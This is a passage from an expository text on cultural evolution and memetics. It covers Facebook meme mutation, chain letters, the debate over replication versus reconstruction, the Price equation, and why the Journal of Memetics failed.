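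### Copied posts on Facebook

Facebook later provided a much larger record of the same kind of copying. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) studied 4,087 memes that users had posted more than 460 million times between April 2009 and October 2011. Each meme was a family of posts with similar wording. Facebook had no "Share" button for such posts yet, so people copied a friend's text, pasted it into their own status and sometimes edited it. Nearly all the posts contained an instruction such as "copy and paste" or "repost".

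The researchers compared each post with earlier posts by the user's friends and treated the closest match as its source. They counted any difference between the two as a mutation. One post from the American debate over health care reads, in part, "No one should die because they cannot afford health care". Its author asked those who agreed to make it their status for the rest of the day. More than 470,000 people copied one version exactly. Across all versions, 11 per cent of copies introduced a change. At that rate, about 31 per cent of lines of descent would still be unchanged after ten rounds of copying.

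A few variants of each meme became very popular, and most hardly spread. Adamic and colleagues found that a model can fit the data well without assuming that the popular variants were better written. In this model, the Yule process, every existing post is equally likely to be copied next, and every new copy has the same chance of containing a change. A variant that already has many copies therefore gains new ones faster, whatever its wording. When changes are very rare, the share of variants with exactly y copies is 1/(y(y + 1)). Half of all variants then have one copy, a sixth have two, and one in a thousand has at least a thousand.

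This formula is close to a power law with an exponent of 2, so variants with ten times as many copies are about a hundred times rarer. Of the 123 memes with the most variants, 121 fitted a power law, and their exponents averaged 2.01. Most changes were therefore probably neutral, and a wording's popularity isn't evidence that the wording helped.

Some wordings seem to have helped texts spread. Adamic and colleagues compared variants of the same meme with and without a given phrase. Variants with "paste if you agree" had on average 2.84 times as many copies as those without it, and for "see how many people" the ratio was 2.85. Another successful formula was a taunt that 95 per cent of readers won't copy the post but the 5 per cent with some good quality will. Variants with this "won't … will" pattern averaged 10.98 copies, against 7.05 for variants overall. In 102 of the 144 memes where the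 pattern appeared, the person who introduced it had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had, so people were probably carrying it from one text to another.

These comparisons are observational. Someone who adds a taunt to a post may also have more friends or choose livelier posts, and the researchers listed the phrases with the highest ratios out of a great many. Still, most of the successful phrases give readers a reason to copy or make the instruction clearer, as one would expect if the content drives the copying. Variants that included stray text from Facebook's buttons, which gives readers no reason to copy, were only a quarter as popular as those without it.

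The health care post also changed to suit new audiences. Adamic and colleagues scored the politics of the people who posted each version from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average was −0.87 for the original, 0.22 for a joke version saying that no one should be without a beer because they cannot afford one, and 0.96 for a version attacking "Obamacare". Selection helped determine which versions spread among which users, but the jokes and attacks came from people who knew the original and deliberately rewrote it.

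### How well chain letters fit the theory

Godfrey-Smith suspected that replicators in human culture might amount to little more than photocopying. Chain letters after 1970 spread mostly by photocopier, and they easily meet his test for a replicator because one page resembles another as a result of being copied. Collectors can trace the resemblance through decades of small changes.

Luck letters also fit the meme's-eye view unusually well because their senders gain so little. The writer of a money chain letter puts a name on a list and hopes to receive cash. The later luck letters had no list of senders, and most of the envelopes had no return address, so their senders gained neither money nor credit. They may have felt relief, but only from a worry the letter had caused. *Parasite Ecology and the Evolution of Religion* (Cullen 1998) applies a rule about parasites to religion. Because chain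 letters pass between friends and colleagues, not from parent to child, the same rule would predict some exploitation. In this case it amounts to little more than stamps, time and worry.

Other chain letters have obvious human beneficiaries. In 1990 an old luck letter asking for five copies spread among American executives and journalists, who passed it on with a growing stack of cover letters from earlier senders. VanArsdale thinks they mainly wanted to be seen in such famous company. The Facebook post about health care let people express a political view they already held. Its wording encouraged them to copy it, as the wording of any good slogan does, but there is no need to look for a beneficiary beyond the people who agreed with it.

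People also write and edit the letters. Dawkins noted that the changes in their wording "arise in the heads of humans". VanArsdale believes that most of the successful changes began as deliberate improvements, though the people who made them often didn't foresee why they would work. Selection can still shape the letters, just as it shaped dachshunds when breeders had a goal in mind. But it explains less of a letter's design than of a virus's, because nobody chooses a virus's mutations.

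The letters also cannot spread without readers who understand them, since a person who cannot read the threat has no reason to copy it. Translators worked from the meaning of the St Jude letter to put it into French, Spanish and Polish, and in one Polish version the lottery winner Constantine Dias became Konstancja Paasa. Understanding a letter can also lead readers not to copy it. VanArsdale's archive has 20 paper luck letters of the main type from 1996, nine from 1997 and only one from 1998. He blames e-mail, which wore out people's patience with chain letters and gave the remaining believers an easier way to obey. He also blames web searches, which led recipients to sceptical articles. He was collecting less by then, but he thinks the decline was too steep for that to explain.

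Chain letters are a poor basis for generalising about culture, mainly because so little of it contains an instruction to copy it. A soup recipe, for example, doesn't tell the cook to send it to friends. Adamic and colleagues chose their posts by searching for such instructions, so their sample cannot show how other ideas spread. Even on Facebook the instruction soon became less important. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that users who can press "Share" no longer need to copy and paste. The button makes an exact copy of any post, whether or not the post includes an instruction to copy it.

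## Drawings copied from hand to hand: replication against reconstruction

A photocopier copies a page whether or not anyone understands it, but most culture passes through people who understand some of it and change it on the way. Dawkins returned to this problem in his 1999 foreword to Blackmore's *The Meme Machine*, with a thought experiment about a Chinese junk, a kind of sailing boat.

Dawkins imagined a line of children in which the first copies a picture of a Chinese junk, the second copies the first child's drawing, and so on. He expected the drawings to get steadily worse until, after 20 children, nobody could recognise the boat. He then replaced drawing with origami. The first child learns by demonstration to fold a junk from a square of paper and teaches the second, who teaches the third. Dawkins expected some lines to fail because a child forgot a step, but in the others he expected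 the twentieth junk to be about as good as the first.

Dawkins argued that the children folding paper were copying instructions. Suppose a clumsy child folds a corner not quite to the centre. The next child can see where the corner was supposed to go and folds it there, so the slip disappears. A child copying a drawing has no instructions to follow, so can't tell which wobbles were deliberate. He concluded that ideas can pass between people faithfully enough for selection to work on them, provided people copy the instructions for making a thing rather than the thing itself.

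In *The Selfish Meme* (1999), a Time essay adapted from the foreword, Dawkins recalled that his father taught him to fold the paper junk when he was about nine. The intermediate stages are a catamaran, a cupboard with doors and a picture in a frame. Dawkins taught his friends, and the skill spread through his boarding school about as fast as measles. His father had learned it at the same school 25 years earlier, during a craze that the matron started.

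### The scribble and the star

The anthropologist Dan Sperber replied in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that an item can stay the same along such a line even if nobody is replicating it. He imagined two chains of drawings, one starting with a meaningless scribble and the other with a five-pointed star drawn without lifting the pen. Each person sees only the previous drawing and reproduces it from memory. The scribble changes a little each time and the changes add up, so a stranger could probably put the shuffled drawings back in rough order. Nobody could do that with the stars, because each person recognises a star and draws one without reproducing the wobbles in the previous drawing.

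The stars are numerous, alike and long-lasting, which are the qualities Dawkins said a successful replicator needs. But the people who draw them already know how to draw a star, so the previous drawing only has to remind them to draw one.

Sperber therefore set three conditions for replication: the original helps to cause the copy, the two are alike, and the likeness comes from the original. These are also the first three conditions on Aunger's list. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the book that contains Sperber's objection, Aunger calls the third condition inheritance. The scribbles don't meet the second condition, because they lose their resemblance even though they get their information from one another. The stars do stay alike, but they fall short of the third condition because they inherit little of that likeness.

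Sperber thought that most culture is like the star, because people have to work out much of what they learn. A child learning the word "dog", for example, can more or less imitate its sound but not its meaning, because nobody can observe a meaning. If an adult looks at a terrier and says "what a nice dog!", the child has to work out that the word also applies to poodles but not to cats. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) uses this example, along with that of a student who can spell and so corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake while taking notes.

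Sperber applied the same reasoning to origami. A child who sees a corner folded nearly to the centre, and folds her own exactly to the centre, has guessed what her teacher was trying to do rather than copied what she saw. She made that guess using what she already knew about squares and about people. Dawkins used this correction of slips to explain how copying could be faithful, but Sperber thought it showed that the children were not copying.

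Each of them is partly right about the junk. Hardly any child would discover the sequence of catamaran, cupboard and picture frame without being taught it, so the order of the folds comes from the teacher and meets the inheritance condition. The neatness of each fold comes largely from the learner. Sperber's objection therefore allows for replicators in human culture, but researchers have to establish in each case where the similarity between copies comes from.

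Aunger accepted that photocopies, faxes and chain letters meet all three of Sperber's conditions. He added web pages that people save to their own computers, because something in the content prompts a person to save the page and software then copies it accurately. But he judged that no model in the memetics literature that put replication inside brains met them. This was awkward for memetics, which Dawkins had introduced to explain what passes between minds, because the clearest replicators in human culture turned out to be on paper and hard disks.

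Scott-Phillips (2017), in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, ran Sperber's thought experiment as a real one and reported that ordinary transmission worked by reconstruction. The experiment illustrates the distinction well, but it doesn't support a claim as general as the title's. Sperber picked the scribble and the star because they behave so differently, and the experiment can show what people do with the items they were given, but not how much of culture resembles either one.

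### Why separate people make the same changes

Sperber had been developing the theory of cultural attraction since the 1990s. According to the theory, people who never meet change an item in the same direction because they share senses, habits of thought and surroundings.

Claidière and colleagues give the example of the word "red". A child hears people apply it to many shades. She shifts its meaning towards the region of the spectrum that stands out in human colour vision, rather than adopting the first shade she heard called red or the average of them all. Other children do the same, so the word keeps its meaning even though each child works it out afresh. Colour vision does less to fix the meaning of "indigo", which varies more between speakers unless they have something like indigo-dyed cloth to remind them.

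As the cloth shows, the causes need not be psychological. Fishermen in one place arrive at similar hooks because they are after the same fish. Existing customs can have the same effect. People who already believe in shamans have a ready interpretation of hallucinations, which in turn seem to confirm the shamans' powers. Attraction theorists have also applied the theory to harmful practices such as bloodletting.

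Calling something an attractor only describes where the changes lead, as Sperber acknowledged. The explanation has to come from whatever pushes them that way. Without that explanation, the theory has the same weakness as memetics, because a theorist could call any lasting custom an attractor just as easily as a successful meme. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers know beforehand where the changes ought to lead. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which the first person in each chain learned invented words paired with random shades. Each later person learned from the previous person's answers. Over 13 people, the invented words came to divide up the colours much as real languages do.

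### What happens to a collection of stars and scribbles

Some simple arithmetic, with invented figures, shows how stars can take over a collection of drawings without anybody preferring to copy them. Suppose that every drawing is either a star or a scribble. In each round people make one copy of every drawing, and the copies replace the originals. Five per cent of the stars come out so badly that the copies are scribbles, and 20 per cent of the scribbles remind the copyist of a star and become one. If p is the share of stars in one round, the share in the next round, p′, is

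p′ = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p

A collection that starts with no stars has 20 per cent stars after one round, 35 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three. The share stops changing when p′ equals p, at 0.20/0.25, or 80 per cent. A collection that starts with only stars falls towards the same level. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so after ten rounds the two collections have about 75 and 81 per cent stars, and hardly anyone could tell which one started with none.

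Individual drawings keep changing after that. Each round, four of every hundred drawings change from stars to scribbles and four change from scribbles to stars, so the total number of each stays the same. Selection plays no part in this stability, because people made exactly one copy of each drawing.

Now suppose people like scribbles better and make two copies of each scribble for every one of a star. The share of copies made from stars is then p/(2 − p) instead of p, so the formula becomes

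p′ = 0.20 + 0.75 × p/(2 − p)

The collection settles at about 37 per cent stars. If copying were perfect, the same preference for scribbles would eliminate the stars. Because a fifth of all copied scribbles become stars, the share of stars could never fall below 20 per cent, however strongly people favoured scribbles.

### Separating selection from transformation

Selection and transformation pull in opposite directions in this example. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 measures how much each contributes:

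w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is 1 if a drawing is a star and 0 if it is a scribble. Its average over the collection, z̄, is therefore the share of stars, and Δz̄ is the change in that share from one round to the next. The number of copies people make of a drawing is w, and its average is w̄. Δz is the average difference in z between a drawing's copies and the drawing itself, and E means the average over all the original drawings.

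The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if people copy stars more than scribbles, negative if they copy stars less, and zero if they copy both equally. The other term measures transformation, with more weight on the drawings that people copy more often.

In a collection that is half stars, where people copy each scribble twice and each star once, the average number of copies (w) is 1.5. If z is 1 for a star and 0 for a scribble, the average of w × z is 0.5, and the selection term is 0.5 − (1.5 × 0.5), or −0.25. For the transformation term, the half that are stars lose 0.05 on their single copy, and the half that are scribbles gain 0.20 on each of two copies, which gives −0.025 + 0.20, or 0.175. The two terms add up to −0.075. Dividing by 1.5 gives −0.05, so the share of stars falls from 50 to 45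 per cent. At 37 per cent the terms are about −0.233 and +0.233, so they cancel and the share stops falling.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, used the equation to show how easily researchers can confuse the two processes. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. The songs varied in predictability, and predictable songs are easier to learn. In the first version, singers with simple songs attracted more pupils. In the second, pupils chose teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising notes and filled in more obvious ones. In the third, the singers with the most complicated songs attracted the most pupils through their prestige, but the pupils still simplified what they heard. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost identical, even though selection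 favoured simple songs in the first, had no effect in the second and favoured complicated songs in the third.

Nettle thinks Darwin may well have been wrong to attribute the success of short, easy words to selection, because speakers can also shorten words as they use them. A dictionary that recorded only the surviving forms would look the same either way.

Nettle suspects that transformation shapes culture more than selection does. Transmission chains give each item exactly one descendant, so selection can't act, yet features such as regular grammar and the common rhythms of human music still appear. But an experiment that excludes selection can't show that selection matters less outside the laboratory. Eriksson and Coultas studied both processes using urban legends. When people retold the legends from memory, the disgusting parts survived better than the rest, and when people could only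 choose which stories to read and pass on, they chose the disgusting ones. Acerbi and Mesoudi thought choice had the larger effect, because the milder material vanished completely from the chains based on choice but not from those based on memory.

The equation only divides up a change that has already happened, and it needs a record of who learned from whom. Bennett and colleagues could reconstruct much of that record for the St Jude letter because nearly every page had a single parent. This is much harder when two scholars send a theory back and forth until neither version is the other's ancestor, or when a song owes a little to hundreds of earlier songs and a few films. In such cases nobody can count descendants, and Nettle doubts that cultural "fitness" even has a definite meaning.

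### Portraits that look at the viewer

Historical studies rarely have such a record, and the lack of one matters in the anthropologist Olivier Morin's (2013) study of European portraits. Sitters in Renaissance portraits increasingly looked straight at the viewer instead of to one side. Morin argued that people have an innate tendency to look at faces that are looking at them, which would make the direct gaze an attractor.

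Acerbi and Mesoudi summarise his main results. Art books were more likely to reproduce portraits with a direct gaze, and such portraits became more common over time. The change came about as younger painters, who used the direct gaze more often, replaced older ones. Individual painters did not move towards it during their careers.

The art books support Morin's claim about what viewers like, but modern editors can't have influenced Renaissance painters. The evidence about careers is more informative about the process, because it rules out the simplest form of transformation, in which each painter gradually drifts towards what pleases the eye. It doesn't show how the younger painters came to differ. They may have altered what their teachers taught them, which would be attraction. Or they may have learned mostly from the popular paintings of the day, which already had a direct gaze, and that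 would be selection. Morin thought a combination of attraction, selection and generational turnover was a promising explanation.

Records of masters and apprentices could separate these possibilities. If masters who favoured the direct gaze trained more apprentices, that would appear in the selection term of Price's equation. If apprentices used the direct gaze more than their own masters did, that would appear in the transformation term, although the researchers would also need to know which other paintings the apprentices had seen.

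*Revisiting the Renaissance gaze through the eyes of machine learning* is a newer, larger test of the same idea. Researchers ran face-analysis software on more than 2,000 digitised pictures, including Renaissance and later European portraits, religious art and Japanese woodblock prints. They found the same Renaissance shift towards the direct gaze, but it reversed after 1600. In religious works, the sitters increasingly looked away. A sitter's fame predicted how widely known a picture became, but gaze direction did not, which fits poorly with Morin's result for art books.

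The reversal is a problem for the simple version of Morin's explanation. An innate liking for direct gaze was presumably as strong in 1700 as in 1500, so it can't by itself account for both a rise and a fall. The theory of attraction allows for local causes, such as a fashion or the purpose of a picture, but its defenders would have to identify what changed around 1600 and show that it also affected how people painted.

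### Selection among ideas that nobody copies exactly

Sperber and his allies had gone further, concluding from reconstruction that selection could have little influence on culture. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, replied with three mathematical models. They thought these were fair criticisms of the informal theories of Dawkins, Dennett and Blackmore, and they were not defending memes. They accepted for the sake of argument that people copy badly and transform what they learn, then asked whether selection would still work.

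One model concerns beliefs about the moon. Each person has a number x, which is 0 for someone who thinks the moon is a conscious being with moods and aims and 1 for someone who thinks it is a big rock. Someone with an intermediate value might think the moon is a rock on some days of the week and has intentions on others, but few people could hold on to such an idea. Learners therefore shift whatever they hear towards one of the extremes. In a simulation with 200 people, anyone who heard a belief above 0.6 moved halfway from it to 1, and anyone who heard one below 0.6 moved halfway from it to 0. Selection was much weaker. The chance that others learned from a person was proportional to 1 + 0.05x, so someone who was certain the moon was a rock was only 5 per cent more likely to be learned from than someone who was certain it was conscious.

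The halving works quickly. After five rounds a belief has only a thirty-second of its original distance left to go, and in practice just two beliefs remain. The share p of people who hold the rock view then follows the standard equation for competing replicators:

Δp = p(w₁ − w̄)/w̄

In this equation, w₁ is how often others learn from a person with the rock view, and w̄ is the average for everyone. The simulated beliefs started evenly spread between 0 and 1, so about 40 per cent were on the rock side. With a 5 per cent advantage, the rock view takes about 53 rounds to go from 40 to 90 per cent. It eventually takes over unless chance eliminates it first, as can happen in a small population. Sperber had expected strong attractors to outweigh selection, but in this model they sort a continuous range of beliefs into two kinds, and weak selection between the two decides the outcome.

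Another model deals with inaccurate copying. Suppose learners choose between two ideas, A and B, and misread the person they are watching 20 per cent of the time. If each learner watches one person, a population in which 80 per cent hold A has only 68 per cent after one round and 61 per cent after two, and it soon approaches an even split. Now suppose everyone holds A, and each learner watches ten people and adopts whichever idea seems more common. The learner will misread two of the ten on average but will still usually see a majority for A, and will end up with B only about 2 per cent of the time. A group can therefore preserve a tradition far more accurately than its members copy one another. This cannot happen in Sperber's chains of drawings, because each person sees only one drawing.

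The remaining model has no exact copies at all. Everyone tries to learn a skill, such as making arrows, from the best practitioner. Most do worse than the person they are imitating, typically by an amount a, but their results vary, and a few do better through luck or a fortunate mistake. If b measures that variation and N is the number of learners, the average skill changes in each round by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

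where ln is the natural logarithm. Skill improves if N is larger than e raised to the power (a/b − 0.577). If the typical loss is five times the variation, 84 learners are enough. If it is seven times the variation, the group needs 616. Henrich has used this reasoning to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology over the past 8,000 years, after a sudden fall in population. Henrich and Boyd noted that some religious beliefs may combine large losses with little variation, in which case the model gives no reason to expect improvement.

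These models show that selection can work without faithful copying, but they give much less support to the idea that a meme promotes its own spread. The arrows improve because people seek out skilled makers, and the view that the moon is a rock spreads because the people who hold it attract more learners. Neither the arrow design nor the view of the moon needs any content that makes people pass it on.

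### The attraction theorists' answer

Sperber and Nicolas Claidière responded in 2007 that selection prevailed easily in the moon model because the belief it favoured was also an attractor. They asked what would happen if a society most admired people with mixed views, at 0.7, say. Learners would choose to learn from these people but shift what they heard towards 1, so everyone would end up believing in the rock, which nobody had particularly admired. Selection would have determined which attractor the society reached, but not the content of the belief at that attractor.

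They also objected that beliefs in the model can never cross the threshold, because every learner moves them further from it. Real learners are less predictable, and some will carry a belief across. For example, if stars and scribbles never changed into each other, any lasting preference for scribbles would eliminate the stars. But some drawings do change in each round, so the result depends on how strong the preference is and how often the changes happen.

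Acerbi and Mesoudi found this more convincing than the claim that selection always dominates, but thought models could not settle the matter. Either side can get the answer it wants by choosing suitable assumptions, and only observation can show which assumptions hold in a particular part of culture.

They also thought that some of the dispute was about words. Claidière and colleagues use "attraction" for any tendency of culture to change in a particular direction. Selection is then one kind of attraction, and selection among faithful copies is a narrower kind. Acerbi and Mesoudi objected that attraction in this broad sense is just cultural evolution under a new name. They preferred to keep the word for changes that people make to what they learn. Boyd and Peter Richerson had already included such changes in their 1985 models as "guided variation".

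On this narrower definition, traditions lie on a scale. Babies' first names are at one end, since parents choose them from an existing stock and rarely alter them. The tale of Cinderella is near the other end, since no two people tell it in the same words. But an item's position depends on the level of detail considered, as it did with Dawkins's definition of a meme. The plot of Cinderella, unlike its wording, passes between tellers almost unchanged. Attraction and selection can also work on the same character. Attraction may explain why so many cultures have stories about the undead, and selection may explain why Dracula is more famous than other vampires.

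Acerbi and Mesoudi expect people to copy most faithfully where they can't see how a thing works or where a nearly correct copy is useless. Someone who gets nine of the ten steps of a Windsor knot right will usually end up with a tangle and not know which step was wrong. Experiments by Flynn and Smith support the first prediction. Adults watched someone open a box using several actions, some of which plainly did nothing, and copied the useless ones too. When the box was transparent and the demonstrator was another participant instead of the experimenter, they left those actions out. A missed fold likewise ruins the origami junk, which helps to explain why its sequence lasts.

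Morin (2016) still partly disagreed. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, he replied that people pass on culture mainly by arguing, communicating and deciding whom to trust, and that none of these abilities need have the purpose of reproducing ideas faithfully. This differs from the view that people are copiers who make mistakes. If Morin is right, each case of faithful transmission needs explaining. Nettle (2017) was more pessimistic. In *Hanging On To The Edges*, he argued that cultural cases vary widely in how closely they resemble genetic ones, and that this seriously weakens hopes for a single Darwinian theory of culture.

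More recently, *A methodology for distinguishing copying and reconstruction in cultural transmission episodes*, by Strachan, Curioni and colleagues, tries to separate the two within a single act of learning. Dawkins's origami junk would suit such a test. Researchers could teach the first child in each line a version in which one corner is folded well short of the centre, without saying whether that is deliberate. If the children are copying, the odd fold should still be there several children later. If they are working out what the folder must have meant, children in separate lines should make the same correction and fold the corner to the centre.

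## The Journal of Memetics, 1997 to 2005: how the research programme failed

Researchers who did not call themselves memeticists ran most of the experiments on copying and reconstruction. Memetics had its own journal from 1997 to 2005, but its contributors spent much of that time debating what a meme is. Their programme is also a test case for their theory, because the idea of the meme reached a large public long before anyone had much evidence for it.

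### How a chapter became a movement

Dawkins introduced memes in about twelve pages of a book about genes. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020) describes the chapter as mainly a device for teaching readers about replicators. Few people took up the idea at first. Jeremy Burman, who published a history of the concept in 2012, traces its later spread to a popular anthology about the mind edited in the early 1980s by Dennett and Hofstadter, who reprinted Dawkins's argument without explaining that it had served a different purpose. Readers could easily take it for a theory of the mind. If Burman is right, people copied the word "meme" exactly but rebuilt its meaning, much as Sperber would expect.

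In 1981 Charles Lumsden and the biologist E. O. Wilson had proposed another word, "culturgen", for much the same thing as "meme". Aunger points out that Wilson later used "meme" seven times in his book *Consilience* and "culturgen" only once. "Meme" may have caught on because of a quality of the word itself, that it is easier to say, or because millions of people had read *The Selfish Gene*.

Dennett gave memes a large part in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Two popular books followed in 1996, Richard Brodie's *Virus of the Mind* and Aaron Lynch's *Thought Contagion*. Brodie thought memes could succeed by pushing any of four "buttons": anger, fear, hunger and lust. Memetics had not yet produced results, but by then enthusiasts had an Internet newsgroup and *Wired* magazine was running articles about memes. Jesiek (2003), in *Betwixt the Popular and Academic*,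 argues that memetics reversed the usual order, in which a field establishes itself among academics before it reaches the public.

In May 1997 Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University announced the Journal of Memetics, a peer-reviewed journal that would be free to read and published only on the Web. Its founders hoped to turn memetics from a popular idea into a science.

### Blackmore's theory of the brain

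The most ambitious book of the period was Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* (1999). She defined a meme as whatever people pass on by imitation, which excludes much social behaviour. For example, British blue tits learned to tear the foil tops off milk bottles, and the habit spread from village to village. In *Gene and Meme* (2024), the latest version of her encyclopedia article, Blackmore doubts that this was a meme. The birds already tore at bark to find food, so a torn bottle top may just have shown them a new place to try.

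Blackmore's boldest claim was that memes drove the growth of the human brain. At some point our ancestors became able to imitate one another. The first skills they copied, perhaps ways of making fire or carrying food, helped them survive, so natural selection favoured good imitators. As imitation improved, there was more to imitate, and the worst imitators fell further behind. Sexual selection may have sped this up if people preferred skilled imitators as mates. Genes for better imitation could then spread even when much of what people imitated was useless to their genes. Blackmore calls this memetic drive. She thinks language began in the same way, as a parasite that later became useful to its hosts.

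On Memetics (2012) quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith's review of Blackmore's book. He wrote that population genetics makes precise predictions and that he had doubted whether memetics could, but that the book had gone "some way" to changing his mind.

Later experiments support one part of her theory, that humans are unusually thorough imitators. In a box-opening experiment similar to the one Flynn and Smith ran with adults, chimpanzees stopped copying useless actions when the box was transparent, but children kept copying them. In another study, young children readily copied such actions, but none of 46 bonobos did.

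However, these results fit the ordinary biological explanation equally well. Copying everything may be a good policy for a child who has to learn techniques that nobody can fully explain, even if it sometimes wastes effort. Chvaja objects that Blackmore's theory doesn't specify the conditions in which memes would drive brain growth, so it is unclear how to test the theory. Fossil skulls show how large a brain was, but not whether what its owner copied was useful.

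### What the journal published

Chvaja counts 41 original studies and four commemorative pieces over the journal's whole run, or about five a year. (He also gives 41 as the number of Web of Science articles that used the word "memetics" between 1986 and 2004, so one of the figures may be a mistake.) Many were about memetics itself, including "Imitation and the Definition of a Meme", "Controversies in Meme Theory" and "On Modelling in Memetics". Blackmore argued that only imitation transmits memes, while Laland and Reader argued that other kinds of social learning can too. Some contributors discussed particular parts of culture. Gottsch, for instance, proposed in 2001 that beliefs about gods succeed when they help believers to have children.

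In 1998 a symposium on memetics passed a motion calling for an end to debates about definitions, but the debates continued. Aunger later concluded that no significant body of empirical research on memes had developed, with studies of birdsong as a limited exception.

The journal closed because it received too few good papers. In March 2005 Blackmore gave a lecture called *Why is there still no science of memes?* She remained "incorrigibly optimistic", but wondered whether the idea was wrong, whether its implications frightened people, or whether others were doing memetics under different names.

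### Looking for memes on Usenet

One of the more serious attempts to find memes in data appeared elsewhere, in the Journal of Theoretical Biology in September 1997. In *Cultural Evolution and Units of Selection in Replicating Text*, Pocklington and Best analysed 11,758 posts to Usenet, a system of public online discussion groups. They wanted to identify the units from the data rather than choose them in advance.

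They first removed very common words and stripped off endings, which left 27,031 terms. They then gave more weight to rarer terms. If n of the m posts contain a term, its rarity score is

log((m − n)/n)

A term that appears in half the posts scores log 1, which is zero. A term that appears in one post in a hundred scores log 99, or about 4.6 using natural logarithms. Pocklington and Best put the weighted terms in a table with a row for each post, and used singular value decomposition to find terms that tended to appear together. This produced 209 sets, including "chlorine, depletion, ozone, stratosphere" and "drink, milk". They treated each set as the trace of a replicating idea.

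To see whether such ideas affected the success of posts, Pocklington and Best examined one thread of 101 posts from a week in September 1995. It was a heated argument about the behaviour of a prolific poster, whom they called James Smith. They measured success by how many posts the thread was receiving at a given time. The thread was busier when posts made more use of the set "james, smith, nazi", with a correlation of 0.70, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that natural selection occurs on Usenet.

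The result does not establish that. They chose this set because its correlation was strong, and they reported only one thread in detail. A quarrel can also increase both posts and insults without the insults causing the posts. A better test would check whether posts that called Smith a Nazi received more replies than other posts in the same thread.

Words can also occur together without being copied. Two chemists who have never read each other's work will both mention chlorine and the stratosphere when they post about the ozone layer, because chlorine destroys ozone there. Their posts would fail Godfrey-Smith's test for replication, since neither chemist's words explain the other's. Usenet software also often inserted the original message into a reply automatically, so some of the copying was real but depended little on what the message said.

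### Edmonds's three challenges

In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, Edmonds (2002) called himself a "memetic agnostic" and set his colleagues three tasks. He predicted that if they failed, academics would increasingly ignore memetics until it became a footnote in the history of science.

Edmonds first asked for one conclusive case study. Its replicator had to be physical and observable, and had to be copied accurately over many generations. The lines of descent had to last long enough for the item to adapt to its surroundings. Researchers also had to show which features made some variants more successful than others, and the numbers had to agree with population genetics, including Price's equation. He suggested modest subjects such as nursery rhymes, or legal phrases that lawyers reuse word for word because a court has already accepted them.

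The Usenet study doesn't meet this standard, because it traces no long lines of descent. The St Jude letters come much closer, because researchers could trace both their descent and the replacement of older versions. But nobody knows how many copies each version produced, so researchers can't apply Price's equation to the letters. Adamic and colleagues later obtained such counts for Facebook posts, although they couldn't be sure which phrases had caused the posts to spread.

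Edmonds next asked for a theory of when a memetic explanation is better than an ordinary one. If someone tells a friend that the number 192 bus runs from Stockport to Manchester, the information is useful because it is true, and people will check the timetable rather than rely on a long chain of hearsay. A nursery rhyme may be different. Almost any rhythmic words might get a child to sleep, so the rhymes that survive may be the ones that are easiest to remember. The theory had to distinguish such cases using information researchers could obtain. Edmonds imagined that it might compare how much a feature helps the meme with how much it helps the person who carries it.

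Edmonds also asked for a computer simulation in which copying emerges from the behaviour of believable individuals who have not simply been programmed to imitate. He compared this to simulating the origin of life from chemicals. This is much harder than the case study, and perhaps unnecessary, because biologists could study natural selection long before they had an account of how life began, and nobody doubts that people imitate.

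### What counts as one meme

Pocklington and Best wanted the unit to be the largest piece of information that reliably survives transmission. Dennett defined the units as the smallest elements that replicate reliably and prolifically. By his definition, both the opening four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and the entire symphony could be memes, since people copy both. Critics such as the philosopher Mary Midgley replied that thought isn't made up of separate units.

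The best answer is that a unit need not have a fixed size. Blackmore (2018), in an earlier edition of *Gene and Meme*, accepts that only some memes are discrete and defines all memes as whatever is copied. Similarly, Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about genes. This answer works well for an individual study. VanArsdale, for example, could follow a postscript, a name or a whole letter, depending on his question.

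However, it doesn't provide a general way to count memes. To measure selection, researchers need to know which variants compete. Two versions of the same postscript clearly compete, but it is much less clear what a belief in hell competes with. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thought the problem was easier with tools, because a hunter who chooses one kind of spear will often leave another behind.

Chvaja blames much of the failure on this search for units. Mendel experimented with peas long before anyone knew the structure of DNA, whereas memeticists started with the idea of a replicator and then tried to find something in culture that fitted it. Blackmore disputes this history because she thinks the people who worried about units were mostly critics. But the many rival definitions that memeticists proposed, and the motion of 1998, suggest memeticists worried about units too.

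### Brains or behaviour

Dawkins said in 1982 that a meme is information in a brain. Lynch agreed, and added that the information must come from another person's memory. By his definition, someone who feels an earthquake remembers it but has no meme of it, while someone who learns about it from the evening news has one. Both definitions are difficult to apply because nobody can read a meme directly from a brain.

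William Benzon and Derek Gatherer therefore located memes outside the head, in pots, songs, dances and spoken words, which researchers can count. But if a meme exists only while someone is performing it, a joke that everybody knows stops existing whenever nobody is telling it.

Blackmore and Dennett answer that a meme is information, which can exist in more than one place. A song is the same on vinyl and on compact disc. This reasonably answers the philosophical question, since a gene's sequence also stays the same when a scientist stores it in a computer. In practice, though, researchers have no way to compare two people's ideas of justice as they can compare two recordings, note by note. In his introduction to *Darwinizing Culture*, a collection of essays that followed a 1999 conference in Cambridge, Aunger reports that Dennett himself doubted whether anyone would ever read memes from the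 brain as biologists read genes from DNA.

### Fitness that isn't just success

Aunger also describes the charge of circularity, the same worry that Stewart-Williams had about whatever survives.

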